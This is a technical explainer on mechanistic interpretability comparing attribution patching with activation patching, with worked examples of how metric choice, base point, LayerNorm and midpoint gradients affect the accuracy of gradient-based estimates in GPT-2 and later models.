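# How the choice of patching metric affects the agreement between attribution patching and activation patching

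## Activation patching, attribution patching and the quantities they measure

Activation patching tests how much one internal part of a neural network affects the model's output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces that part's output with the value it took on another prompt, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how much the model's output changes. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate this change without running the experiment. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by what its parts do. Both also need a metric, a single number computed from the model's output, to measure the change. Researchers use several metrics, and how well the estimate matches the experiment depends partly on which one they choose.

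### The prompt pair

Much of this literature leans on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finishes sentences like this one:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (right answer: Mary)
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (right answer: John)

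The two prompts come from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the essay that introduced the gradient method, and differ by only one word. Both require the model to process English text and predict a name, so any difference between the two runs relates to who receives the bag.

The model computes its answer mostly by addition. Each word position carries a vector, the residual stream, and every component reads that vector and adds its output to it. The relevant components are attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, a final LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. This step is close to linear when a patch makes up a small part of the vector, but far from linear when it replaces most of it.

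A matrix then turns the vector into logits, one raw score z(t) for every token t in the vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Finally the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp z(t) / Σ exp z(v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and that the right name got 49% of the probability. The model almost always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, but about half of the probability goes to tokens other than the right name.

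### The experiment and the estimate

Take one component, say a single attention head. Write a for its activation in the run that will receive the patch, a + δ for its activation in the other run, and M for the patching metric, the number read off the output. With everything else about the receiving run held fixed, M is a function of that one activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the true effect as

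Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Activation patching measures Δ directly. The researcher saves the activations from one prompt, runs the model on the other prompt, runs it again with the head's output overwritten by the saved one, and takes the difference in the metric between the last two runs. Each additional component needs its own forward pass. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but much harder for individual neurons at individual positions. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

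Attribution patching replaces the curve M with its tangent at a. The estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ,

the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, multiplied entry by entry with the change in the activation and then summed. The saving comes from backpropagation, which delivers the gradient for every component in the same sweep. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass therefore cover the whole model. Nanda puts a backward pass at about twice the cost of a forward one, so the bill is roughly four forward passes. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 120,000 forward passes, which makes the estimate some 30,000 times cheaper.

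The attribution patching estimate would be exact if M were linear between a and a + δ. Nonlinearity can come from the part of the network between the component and the logits, which contains attention softmaxes, MLP nonlinearities and LayerNorms, and from the metric itself, since a probability is a nonlinear function of the logits while a logit difference is linear. The choice of metric doesn't affect the nonlinearity inside the network, but it determines how much more is added and whether the gradient is taken in a saturated region, where the slope is close to zero and is a poor predictor of the effect of a large change.

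### Two directions, two base points

Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which components the model needs to maintain its behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and shows which components are enough to restore that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric. For example, if a later component responds only when heads A and B both carry the clean signal, corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted. If the component needs only one of the two heads, corrupting A alone does nothing, but restoring A alone restores the behaviour. The true effect of a patch therefore depends on its direction, regardless of any error in estimating it.

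The patching direction also determines the base point, which is the run where attribution patching takes its gradient. The formula uses the gradient at a, which comes from the run that receives the patch, so noising uses a gradient from the clean run and denoising uses one from the corrupted run. Nanda uses denoising, while Kramár and colleagues use noising. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) also uses noising. Zhang and Wang's introduction places the linear approximation at a corrupted activation, but their notation table places it at a clean one. An appendix describes a path from clean to corrupted, which is consistent with the table.

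On the IOI pair, the two base points are far apart by some measures. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that swapping the second name cut GPT-2 small's average probability for the original correct answer from near one half to 0.03. The swap roughly negates the logit difference. The gradient of the probability is therefore taken at a very different part of the softmax curve depending on the patching direction, while the gradient of the logit difference does not pass through the output softmax.

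### The metrics

Suppose a clean run has the average values above, with a logit difference of 3.56 and a probability of 0.49 for Mary, which puts John's probability at about 0.014. If noising one head lowers Mary's logit by 1 and leaves every other logit unchanged, each metric changes differently.

| Metric | Formula | Clean run | After the patch | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single logit | z(Mary) | z | z − 1 | −1 |
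| Logit difference | z(Mary) − z(John) | 3.56 | 2.56 | −1 |
| Log-probability | log p(Mary) | −0.71 | −1.34 | −0.63 |
| Probability | p(Mary) | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Probability difference | p(Mary) − p(John) | 0.48 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ p_clean(t) · log [p_clean(t) / p(t)] | 0 | 0.12 | +0.12 |

The single logit is the simplest metric, but its zero is arbitrary, so a component that raises all logits equally looks important even though the output probabilities don't change. The logit difference removes that problem. It is the usual metric for IOI because a head that raises the logits of names in general raises Mary and John alike, so its effect cancels. Papers often rescale the logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda do, so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

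Mary's log-probability equals Mary's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting John's log-probability from Mary's cancels the shared denominator and gives the logit difference exactly. The negative log-probability is the cross-entropy loss that language models minimise in training. Log-probability can be computed without choosing a specific wrong answer, which makes it convenient for factual prompts, such as those asking for a city, where many wrong answers are possible. Kramár and colleagues report all their main results in negative log-probability, and Zhang and Wang use the log-probability throughout their main experiments.

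Probability is the easiest of these metrics to explain, and it has been used in work on where models store facts. The probability difference extends it to tasks with several right answers. In the Greater-Than task, where a model completes "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17", it is the total probability of all later years minus that of the rest. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one, so it doesn't require specifying a correct answer. Researchers use it to search for circuits, the small subnetworks behind a behaviour, when they want to detect any departure from the original model, helpful or harmful.

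### Measuring agreement

For one component, the relative error is |Δ̂ − Δ| / |Δ|. This ratio becomes very large when the true effect is near zero, as it is for many components, so papers pool the errors across components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute effects. Zhang and Wang's "top-5 relative error" is the average absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects.

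The reported error depends heavily on how heads are pooled. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, on factual prompts, Zhang and Wang report a median relative error of about 4% over all heads and a top-5 relative error of about 69%. Presumably the typical head has little effect and is easy to estimate, while the few that drive the answer are harder to estimate. Comparing percentages across papers means little without checking what each one uses as the denominator.

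Correlation and slope come from plotting true effects against estimates, with one dot per component. If they agree perfectly, every dot lies on the diagonal. Syed and colleagues made this plot for the connections between components in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They found a squared correlation (R²) of 0.27 and a best-fit line with slope 0.531, and took the slope as a sign that attribution patching doubles the real effects. That interpretation looks too strong, because scatter alone accounts for the slope. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and in an ordinary least-squares fit the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The spreads must therefore have been almost equal, and fitting the line the other way round would also have given a slope of about one half. A slope is evidence of systematic over- or underestimation only when the correlation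 is high.

Rank agreement measures whether the estimates put the components in the right order, regardless of the size of the effects. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of component pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Zhang and Wang found τ between 0.35 and 0.72 across several models and tasks. Even when the overall ranking is decent, individual components can be badly misranked. One GPT-2 head that takes part in the IOI task ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, because attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

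Recall of the top effects is the share of the K components with the largest true effects that also appear among the K largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues use a related measure, the number of forward passes needed to find all K of these components by going down the list of estimates from the top and checking each one with activation patching. An overestimated component adds one unnecessary pass, whereas an underestimated one may be millions of places down the list. The researchers state that they did not test whether the estimated sizes were accurate, because activation patching measures the sizes during checking.

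None of these measures makes sense across two metrics, because a change of metric moves the estimate and the true effect together. In the worked example, the gradient at the clean run predicts −1 for the logit difference, −0.51 for the log-probability and −0.25 for the probability. The log-probability estimate is off by 19%, because the true effect in that unit is −0.63. Set against the −1 in the logit-difference row it would seem off by half, and that comparison would be meaningless. The probability estimate, against its own true effect of −0.23, is off by 9%. (That probability beats log-probability here is an accident of starting near one half, where the probability curve is at its straightest.)

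Activation patching effects under two metrics can differ by more than a change of units. GPT-2 small contains two heads that reduce its preference for the correct name, and Zhang and Nanda tried to find them by denoising. Both heads stood out under the logit difference, but one of them, head 10 in layer 11, did not stand out under probability. The corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the head's measured effect was −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head stood out under probability, while both still did under the logit difference. An attribution estimate that scored these heads near zero under probability would agree very well with activation patching under probability, but would miss both heads.

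## How a saturating metric adds error to the estimate

The error in an attribution patching estimate comes partly from the network and partly from the metric. The chain rule separates the two parts, and this separation follows from the metrics' definitions alone. The worked examples are calculations from those definitions, not measurements on models.

### Metric curvature and network curvature

Zhang and Wang write the error as

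Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the entries of the activation. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch size. H reflects the whole calculation from the activation to the metric. We can isolate the metric's contribution by splitting this calculation at the logits and writing M(a) = g(z(a)), where z(a) is the list of logits the model produces when the component has activation a, and g is the formula that turns them into one number.

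Let u(t) = ∇z(t) · δ be the first-order change in token t's logit, and let g_t be the derivative of g with respect to that logit. The attribution estimate is then Σ g_t u(t), and the leading error is

½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σ g_st u(s) u(t) + ½ Σ g_t (δᵀH_t δ).

Here g_st is the second derivative of g with respect to the logits of tokens s and t, H_t is the Hessian of token t's logit, and the sums run over all tokens. The g_st term is the metric curvature, which is how g curves along the change in the logits. The H_t term is the network curvature, which is how the logits curve, weighted by the gradient of g.

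A single logit is one entry of z, and a logit difference is one entry minus another. Both are linear in z, so every g_st and all higher derivatives of g are zero. A linear metric therefore has no metric curvature and adds nothing to the remainder. The network curvature stays in the formula for every metric with a usable gradient, because the weights g_t that produce the estimate also multiply the bend of the logits. (KL divergence at the clean run has every g_t equal to zero, which removes both the network curvature and the estimate.) For a metric with a usable gradient, the network curvature is zero only if the logits respond linearly to the patch or their bends happen to cancel. A logit difference gets some cancellation, since any bend that Mary's and John's logits share drops out.

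Optimisation researchers have long used the same split for a network's weights. *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024) points out that the network part is zero if the logits depend linearly on the weights, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian, as what remains after dropping that part. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) applies the split to activations, the case relevant to patching. With a logit difference, the Gauss-Newton part is zero, so all the second-order error comes from the network part, which optimisers drop.

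A linear metric removes only the final softmax and leaves the nonlinearities inside the network, such as LayerNorm. Nanda notes that an attention weight follows a sigmoid curve when everything else is fixed, so attention can saturate in the same way as the output. The main experiments in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* use the logit difference, a linear metric, and still show sizeable errors. On a single prompt, many components' errors share a sign, a pattern the output softmax can't have caused because the logit difference doesn't include it.

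Zhang and Wang found that, in three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's activation was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. They attribute the gap to the downstream network, but their metric was the log-probability, so the measured curvature also includes the effect of the output softmax.

### Two answers and one large patch

The metric curvature is easiest to see in a model that can only answer Mary or John. The logit difference d = z(Mary) − z(John) then determines everything, and Mary's probability is

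p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The slope of p with respect to d is p(1 − p), and the slope of log p is 1 − p. Both approach zero as p approaches 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the softmax gradient for any number of classes and likewise warn that probability gradients in image classifiers tend to vanish when the output is close to saturation.

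Suppose d responds linearly to the patch, so the network contributes no error. In the clean run, d = 4 and p = 0.982. The patch lowers d to the corrupted run's value of 0, where p = 0.5. Denoising raises d from 0 to 4.

| Metric | True change, d from 4 to 0 | Estimate from the clean run | True change, d from 0 to 4 | Estimate from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −4 | −4 | +4 | +4 |
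| Probability | −0.482 | −0.071 | +0.482 | +1.0 |
| Log-probability | −0.675 | −0.072 | +0.675 | +2.0 |

From the clean run, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 7 for probability and 9 for log-probability. From the corrupted run, it is too large by factors of about 2 and 3. The corrupted-run estimates aren't even possible outcomes: adding 1.0 to a probability of 0.5 gives 1.5, and adding 2.0 to a log-probability of −0.69 gives a number above zero. (The KL divergence from the clean run rises from 0 to 0.60 when d falls from 4 to 0, while its estimate is exactly 0.)

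The flat slope at d = 4 causes little error when a patch is small. If the patch lowers d by only 0.1, the estimates fall short of the true effects by about 5% for both probability and log-probability. Lowering d by 1 gives a shortfall of about 40%, and lowering it by 4 gives 85% for probability and 89% for log-probability. Because even the percentage error grows with the size of the effect, the estimates are worst for the components that matter most, which are the ones a researcher is looking for. The errors Zhang and Wang report on factual prompts fit this pattern, since they are small for the median head and large for the top five. But the error from the network's own curvature also grows with patch size, so we can't tell from those figures alone how much of the error the metric caused.

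The second-order formula describes the error well for small changes in d but poorly for the full patch. As a fraction of the estimate, the metric curvature term is (½ − p) · Δd for probability and −½ p · Δd for log-probability, where Δd is the change in d. At d = 4 both are roughly half the size of Δd, which accounts for the 5% error at a change of 0.1. For the full patch, adding the second-order term, as Zhang and Wang's Hessian-vector correction does, would move the two estimates only to about −0.21, still less than half the true effects. From the corrupted run, the term is exactly zero for probability because the sigmoid has its inflection point at d = 0, so the estimate would stay at twice the true effect. For log-probability, the term would cut the estimate from 2.0 to 0.

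Using the logit difference removes the metric's error, but doesn't guarantee a smaller total error. In the two-answer model, the slope of the metric multiplies both the estimate and the network's second-order error, so that error is the same fraction of the estimate under all three metrics. Probability and log-probability add their own error, which can have the opposite sign. For example, if the gradient of a patch at d = 0 predicts a rise of 1 in d and the true rise is 1.5, the logit-difference estimate is 33% too small. The log-probability estimate is 0.5 against a true effect of 0.492, because the flattening of log p almost exactly offsets the part of the rise in d that the gradient missed. Such cancellation happens by chance, but it can make a saturating metric more accurate than a linear one on particular components.

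### The effect of the base point

Whether an estimate is too small or too large depends on where the patch starts and whether it raises or lowers d. The log-probability curve bends downwards everywhere, so its tangent lies above it and understates falls and overstates rises. Noising a component that supports the right answer lowers d, so the clean-run estimate understates the loss, while noising one that works against the right answer raises d, so the estimate overstates the gain. Both errors can therefore occur in a single list of clean-run estimates. As an example of an overstated gain, if d goes from 4 to 5, the log-probability estimate is 0.018 and the true effect is 0.011.

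Nanda describes the same asymmetry in terms of saturation. When a patch moves an important nonlinearity out of a saturated region, the linear approximation predicts almost no effect where activation patching finds a large one. When a patch moves the nonlinearity into saturation, the approximation overestimates the effect. Nanda prefers overestimation in a screening method because it leads only to an extra check. This is a reason to use the corrupted run as the base point for a saturating metric.

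Denoising avoids this error only if the metric isn't also saturated in the corrupted run. The IOI name swap roughly negates the logit difference d, so a corrupted run with d near −4 is more realistic than one with d near 0. Probability is as flat at −4 as at +4, because the sigmoid levels off at both ends. Log-probability is nearly linear there, with a slope of 0.98. If denoising one component raises d from −4 to −3, log-probability rises by 0.970 and the estimate is 0.982, an error of just over 1%. Probability rises by 0.029 and the estimate is 0.018, an error of 40%. So log-probability behaves almost like a logit difference when the right answer starts out very unlikely. This advantage fades if a patch is strong enough to raise d from −4 to 4, where the log-probability estimate is 7.9 and the true effect is 4.0.

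Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of saturation in GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17 of their patching sweep, a modest increase in the logit difference produces a jump in probability, after which both the probability and the log-probability level off. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Similarly, in the two-answer model, raising d by 2 adds 46 percentage points to the probability when d starts at −1, but fewer than 2 when d starts at 4.

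Taking the gradient partway along the patch reduces the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take it at the midpoint between the two activations and prove that, when a patch replaces the whole activation, the second-order error disappears and only a third-order error remains. In the example, the midpoint is d = 2, where the estimated sizes are 0.420 for probability and 0.477 for log-probability. This cuts the shortfalls from 85% and 89% to 13% and 29%. Averaging the estimates from the two ends also cancels the second-order error, but the average for log-probability is still 1.04 against a true size of 0.675, because the estimate from the corrupted run is much too large.

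Neither prompt produces the halfway activation on its own, so each component needs a separate run with only that component moved halfway, which loses most of attribution patching's speed. Moving every component halfway at once is faster, but each component's score then also includes its interactions with the others. Zhang and Wang make this point about integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many steps along the path.

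### Ranking components on one prompt

Researchers often need only the ranking of the components, and a saturated metric can rank them far more accurately than its errors in effect size suggest. For any number of answers, the gradient of the probability p is p times the gradient of log p, and p is the same for every component on a given prompt. Switching from log-probability to probability therefore multiplies every component's estimate by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

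Preliminary tests on image classifiers by Lerma and Lucas fit this result. They barely saw a difference between probability and log-probability in heatmaps drawn with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to mark the parts of an image behind a classification. The choice did make a difference with RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients over a sequence of interpolated images. This is probably because p changes from one interpolated image to the next, so by the identity, the two sets of gradients no longer differ by one constant factor.

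With only two answers, the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the logit difference d, so d, p and log p all give the same ranking of estimates. If the network is linear, that ranking also matches the true effects, because p and log p both rise whenever d does. Log-probability estimates can therefore have a perfect rank correlation with activation patching even when most of them are several times too small.

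Estimated and true effects give the same order when components are ranked by signed effect, from most negative to most positive, but the order can differ when researchers rank by absolute size. Suppose that noising one component raises d from 4 to 7 and noising another lowers it from 4 to 2. The log-probability estimates are +0.054 and −0.036, so the first component ranks higher. The true effects are +0.017 and −0.109, so the second component's effect is about six times as large. Zhang and Wang rank heads by magnitude in their circuit experiments, and many screening lists are also ordered this way.

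### Averaging over prompts

The factor is constant only within a prompt. Most studies average effects over many prompts, and the model assigns its answer a higher probability on some than on others. Suppose component X matters only on prompt A, where noising it reduces d from 6 to 0, and component Y matters only on prompt B, where noising it reduces d from 1 to 0. The table gives the size of each drop. Averaging over the two prompts halves every entry, so the order stays the same.

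| | Component X | Component Y |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, true and estimated | 6 | 1 |
| Log-probability, true | 0.691 | 0.380 |
| Log-probability, estimated from the clean run | 0.015 | 0.269 |
| Probability, true | 0.498 | 0.231 |
| Probability, estimated from the clean run | 0.015 | 0.197 |

X has the larger true effect under every metric. The logit-difference estimates keep that order, while the probability and log-probability estimates reverse it by a wide margin.

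The reversal occurs because log-probability multiplies each prompt's change in d by 1 − p before averaging. This factor is 0.269 on prompt B and 0.0025 on prompt A, so one unit of change in d counts more than 100 times as much on prompt B, where the model is unsure. Averages from clean runs therefore give more weight to such prompts and can hide a component that works mainly on the easy ones. Adding more prompts doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the weighting rather than sampling noise.

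The corrupted runs give a different result because both have d = 0 in this example and so receive equal weights. The log-probability estimates are 3.0 for X and 0.5 for Y, which are both too large but in the right order. If the corrupted runs had strongly negative d instead, the log-probability weights would be close to 1 on every prompt. The probability weights, p(1 − p), would still differ between prompts because they shrink as p approaches either 0 or 1.

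### What changes with a full vocabulary

A real language model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. Probability and log-probability still rank the estimates identically on one prompt, but the logit difference can now rank them differently. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a result for image heatmaps that shows why. Applied to the log-probability of Mary, it reads

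∇ log p(Mary) = Σ p(t) · ∇[z(Mary) − z(t)], with the sum running over every token t except Mary.

The log-probability estimate is thus a weighted sum of logit-difference estimates, one for each competing token, weighted by that token's probability. At the average values for the clean IOI run, the weights add up to 0.51, and John's weight is only 0.014, so more than 97% of the total weight falls on comparisons between Mary and tokens other than John. In the corrupted run, John is the favoured answer and has a much larger weight. Changing the base point therefore changes both the steepness of the curve and which comparison the log-probability estimate mostly reflects.

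In GPT-2 small, saturation also differs between the two names' logits. If Mary and John were the only possible answers, a logit difference of 3.56 would give Mary a probability of 0.97 and a log-probability slope of 0.028. In GPT-2 small, the same logit difference goes with a probability of 0.49, so the slope with respect to Mary's logit is 0.51. The two-answer model therefore greatly exaggerates saturation for components that write to Mary's logit. For components that write to John's logit, however, the log-probability is still nearly flat, with a slope of −0.014.

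Compare three patches on that run, each of which changes one logit and leaves the rest alone:

| Patch | Change in logit difference | Log-probability of Mary, estimated | Log-probability of Mary, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's logit falls by 1 | −1 | −0.51 | −0.63 |
| John's logit rises by 2 | −2 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| John's logit rises by 5 | −5 | −0.07 | −1.12 |

The logit difference ranks raising John's logit by 2 above lowering Mary's by 1, while log-probability ranks them the other way, whether the effects are estimated or measured. Better estimates wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the metrics measure different quantities. Raising John's logit by 5 does produce an estimation error. It has the largest true effect of the three changes on log-probability, but its estimated effect is about one seventh of the estimate for lowering Mary's logit. With a full vocabulary, the estimated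 log-probability ranking can therefore be wrong on a single prompt, even when the network is linear and the effects are signed.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found signs of the same weak gradient when they trained directions inside language models. They trained each direction so that patching along it would switch the model to the answer of another prompt, and their loss was cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of that answer. The resulting directions usually moved the logit difference further than replacing the whole prompt did. Among the 1,124 combinations of model and task where a direction could reliably do this, directions trained with cross-entropy failed to in 28, and in 27 of those the original answer already had a low probability. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that lowering the logit of an already improbable answer barely reduces the loss.

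*DOME* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, gives the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits as the softmax covariance matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Substituting this into the error formula shows that, for a full vocabulary, the metric curvature of log-probability is minus half the variance of the logit changes u(t), with each token weighted by its probability. When Mary's logit falls by 1, the variance is 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.25. Subtracting half of that from the estimate of −0.51 gives −0.635, close to the true −0.63. When John's logit rises by 5, the same correction moves the estimate only from −0.07 to −0.24, because the variance is calculated using John's low probability before the patch.

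Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities over single raw logits. A logit's zero point is arbitrary, so two networks with identical probabilities can have very different logit gradients. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. Attribution patching falls under this exception because it uses one gradient at one base point, and using a logit difference avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero.

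## Logit difference in GPT-2 and later models

A logit difference is linear in the logits, so experiments with this metric show how much error comes from the network alone. The size of that error depends mostly on which component is patched. Agreement is usually close for attention heads and very close for single neurons, but it is poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

### GPT-2 small on the IOI task

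Nanda compared the two methods on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, using the logit difference as the metric and the corrupted run as the base point. The attribution patching estimates matched the activation patching results well for the outputs of attention heads and for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside them. They also matched well for whole attention layers and for MLP layers other than the first. They matched poorly for the residual stream, although a map of the estimates still gave a rough idea of where the information travelled.

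Nanda's evidence is a set of scatter plots without summary statistics. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching for the same model and task. Using 100 IOI prompt pairs, a logit difference and gradients from the clean run, they found correlations of 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.75 for the residual stream and 0.20 for MLP outputs. The MLP correlation looks much worse than Nanda's account suggests, but the first MLP layer may explain most of the discrepancy. Their plots also show inaccurate estimates at that layer, and a few large errors can greatly lower a correlation.

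Nanda's explanation is the size of the patch relative to the rest of the residual stream. A late head adds a little to a vector that already holds the output of many components, whereas the first MLP layer writes to a nearly empty stream. That layer is also a problem in GPT-2 small because it works like an extension of the token embedding, which later layers use to identify the token at a position. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and the points between two of them need not represent anything, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond smoothly along the line between them.

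Attribution patching can also give a large estimate for a head whose true effect is small. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables one of the heads that copy the right name to the output. Their response is strongly nonlinear, and Nanda notes that it can be large partway from corrupted to clean but cancel out over the full step. A gradient taken at one end may then give a large estimate for a backup head that shows little effect under activation patching. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, since a researcher looking for a circuit would want to know about such heads.

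### The final LayerNorm

A logit difference is linear in the output of the final LayerNorm, but not in the residual stream that enters it. LayerNorm subtracts its input's mean and divides by the standard deviation, which scales the centred vector to a fixed length. Let r be the centred residual stream at the last position of the receiving run. Nanda works out that LayerNorm's derivative drops any change along r and keeps any change perpendicular to r, as if the length of the vector stayed the same.

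This is correct for tiny changes. Making r slightly longer has no effect after rescaling, and a small change perpendicular to r hardly alters its length. A perpendicular patch one tenth as long as r lengthens the vector by 0.5%, while one as long as r lengthens it by 41%. Most head outputs should be closer to the first case, because unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

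Replacing the whole vector is harder. Suppose the other run's vector r′ has the same length as r and lies at an angle θ to it, and let d and d′ be the logit differences of the two runs. Patching r′ over r just before the final LayerNorm gives

true effect = d′ − d,

estimate = d′ − d cos θ.

The patch removes a share 1 − cos θ of the old vector r. Because r′ is as long as r, LayerNorm does not restore that share, and the old answer loses the same share of its support. The derivative does not include this loss, because it represents the removal as a change of length, which LayerNorm would undo.

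For an IOI pair with d = −3.56 and d′ = 3.56, the true effect is 7.12. The estimate is 6.64 when θ is 30°, 5.34 at 60° and 3.56 at 90°. The relative error can be much larger if both runs favour the same answer. For example, when d rises from 4 to 5 and θ is 30°, the true effect is 1 but the estimate is 1.54.

Nanda's remedy is to treat the scale factor as a constant in the backward pass, either by stopping the gradient at the scale or by overwriting the scale with its saved value. The estimate above then becomes (|r′|/|r|) d′ − d, which is exact if the two vectors have equal lengths. If r′ is 20% longer than r, the IOI estimate is 7.83, which is 10% too high. Nanda thinks the remedy is sound unless the model uses LayerNorm to compute something, in which case it would be badly wrong.

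Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that freezing the LayerNorm scale can introduce. For each head in GPT-2 small, they calculated the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the scale frozen, then compared it with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. The average gap was 49% of the average effect. The error may be much smaller for a logit difference than for the single logit they used, because a change in scale multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which can change one logit a lot while barely changing the difference between two.

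The same researchers also tested whether LayerNorm causes the poor results on the residual stream. They removed it from GPT-2 small by replacing each variable scale with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuning the model as they went. They then ran both patching methods on 480 IOI prompts, with a normalised logit difference as the metric, and compared the results with those from a copy of GPT-2 small fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm in place.

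Attribution patching was no more accurate without LayerNorm. Its error averaged 0.026 higher across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the difference is well within the noise. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinearities. Retraining could have added curvature elsewhere to make up for the missing LayerNorms, but that curvature would have to reproduce the old error almost exactly in each layer.

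### Gradients at the base point and at the midpoint

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared their midpoint gradients with base-point gradients. Their metric is the difference between two logits, averaged over many prompt pairs. Most of their test sets use every pair in both directions. They began with the last layer's output at the final position. In most models, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after this output, so replacing it changes the metric by exactly the difference between the metric's values in the two runs.

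The LayerNorm calculation above predicts that the base-point estimate, averaged over both directions, is (1 + cos θ)/2 times the true effect, whatever d and d′ are. At the midpoint, r′ − r is at right angles to the midpoint vector, so the derivative removes no part of r′ − r. But the midpoint vector is only cos(θ/2) times as long as r, and dividing by its length makes the estimate 1/cos(θ/2) times the true effect. At 30°, the base-point estimate is 6.7% too low and the midpoint estimate is 3.5% too high. For small angles, the midpoint error is about half the size of the base-point error and has the opposite sign.

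Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the same relation for smooth functions in general, and their measurements on thirteen models fit it closely. The midpoint and base-point errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, and the median ratio of midpoint error to base-point error was −0.52. The median midpoint error ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the true effect, depending on the model, so the base-point errors were probably about twice as large. Adding one third of the base-point estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate cancels the leading error and leaves an error of about 0.1% in the 30° example.

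These small errors are hard to reconcile with Nanda's view that LayerNorm ruins the estimates for the residual stream near the final layer. Averaging over both directions hides some of the error, so estimates for individual prompts can be much worse than the averages. In the example where d rises from 4 to 5, the estimate is 1.54 in one direction and 0.33 in the other, but the average of 0.93 looks accurate. Still, the small errors and the result from the model without LayerNorm together suggest that LayerNorm explains less of the problem than Nanda supposed.

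Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched the whole residual stream at single positions throughout six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. The midpoint estimate was typically 1% to 3% above the true effect, and at most 5% to 10% above it in the middle layers. It was closer to the true effect than the base-point estimate at 79% to 86% of sites. A linear estimate can therefore work for the residual stream, at least on average over many prompts, if the gradient comes from halfway along the patch.

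Gemma-2-9B was the main exception. It passes its final logits through a soft cap, κ tanh(z/κ), which flattens out for large values. The difference between two capped logits therefore saturates, unlike an ordinary logit difference. Removing the cap closed most of the gap between Gemma-2 and the other models.

### Relevance patching in eight models

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes the backward pass. It freezes the LayerNorm scale, as Nanda proposed, and part of each neuron's activation function. GPT-2's neurons compute xΦ(x), where x is the neuron's input and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. RelP holds Φ(x) constant, which replaces the tangent at x with a line through zero. For example, if a patch moves a neuron's input from 1 to 0, its output falls by 0.84. The tangent predicts a fall of 1.08, while the line through zero gives exactly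 0.84.

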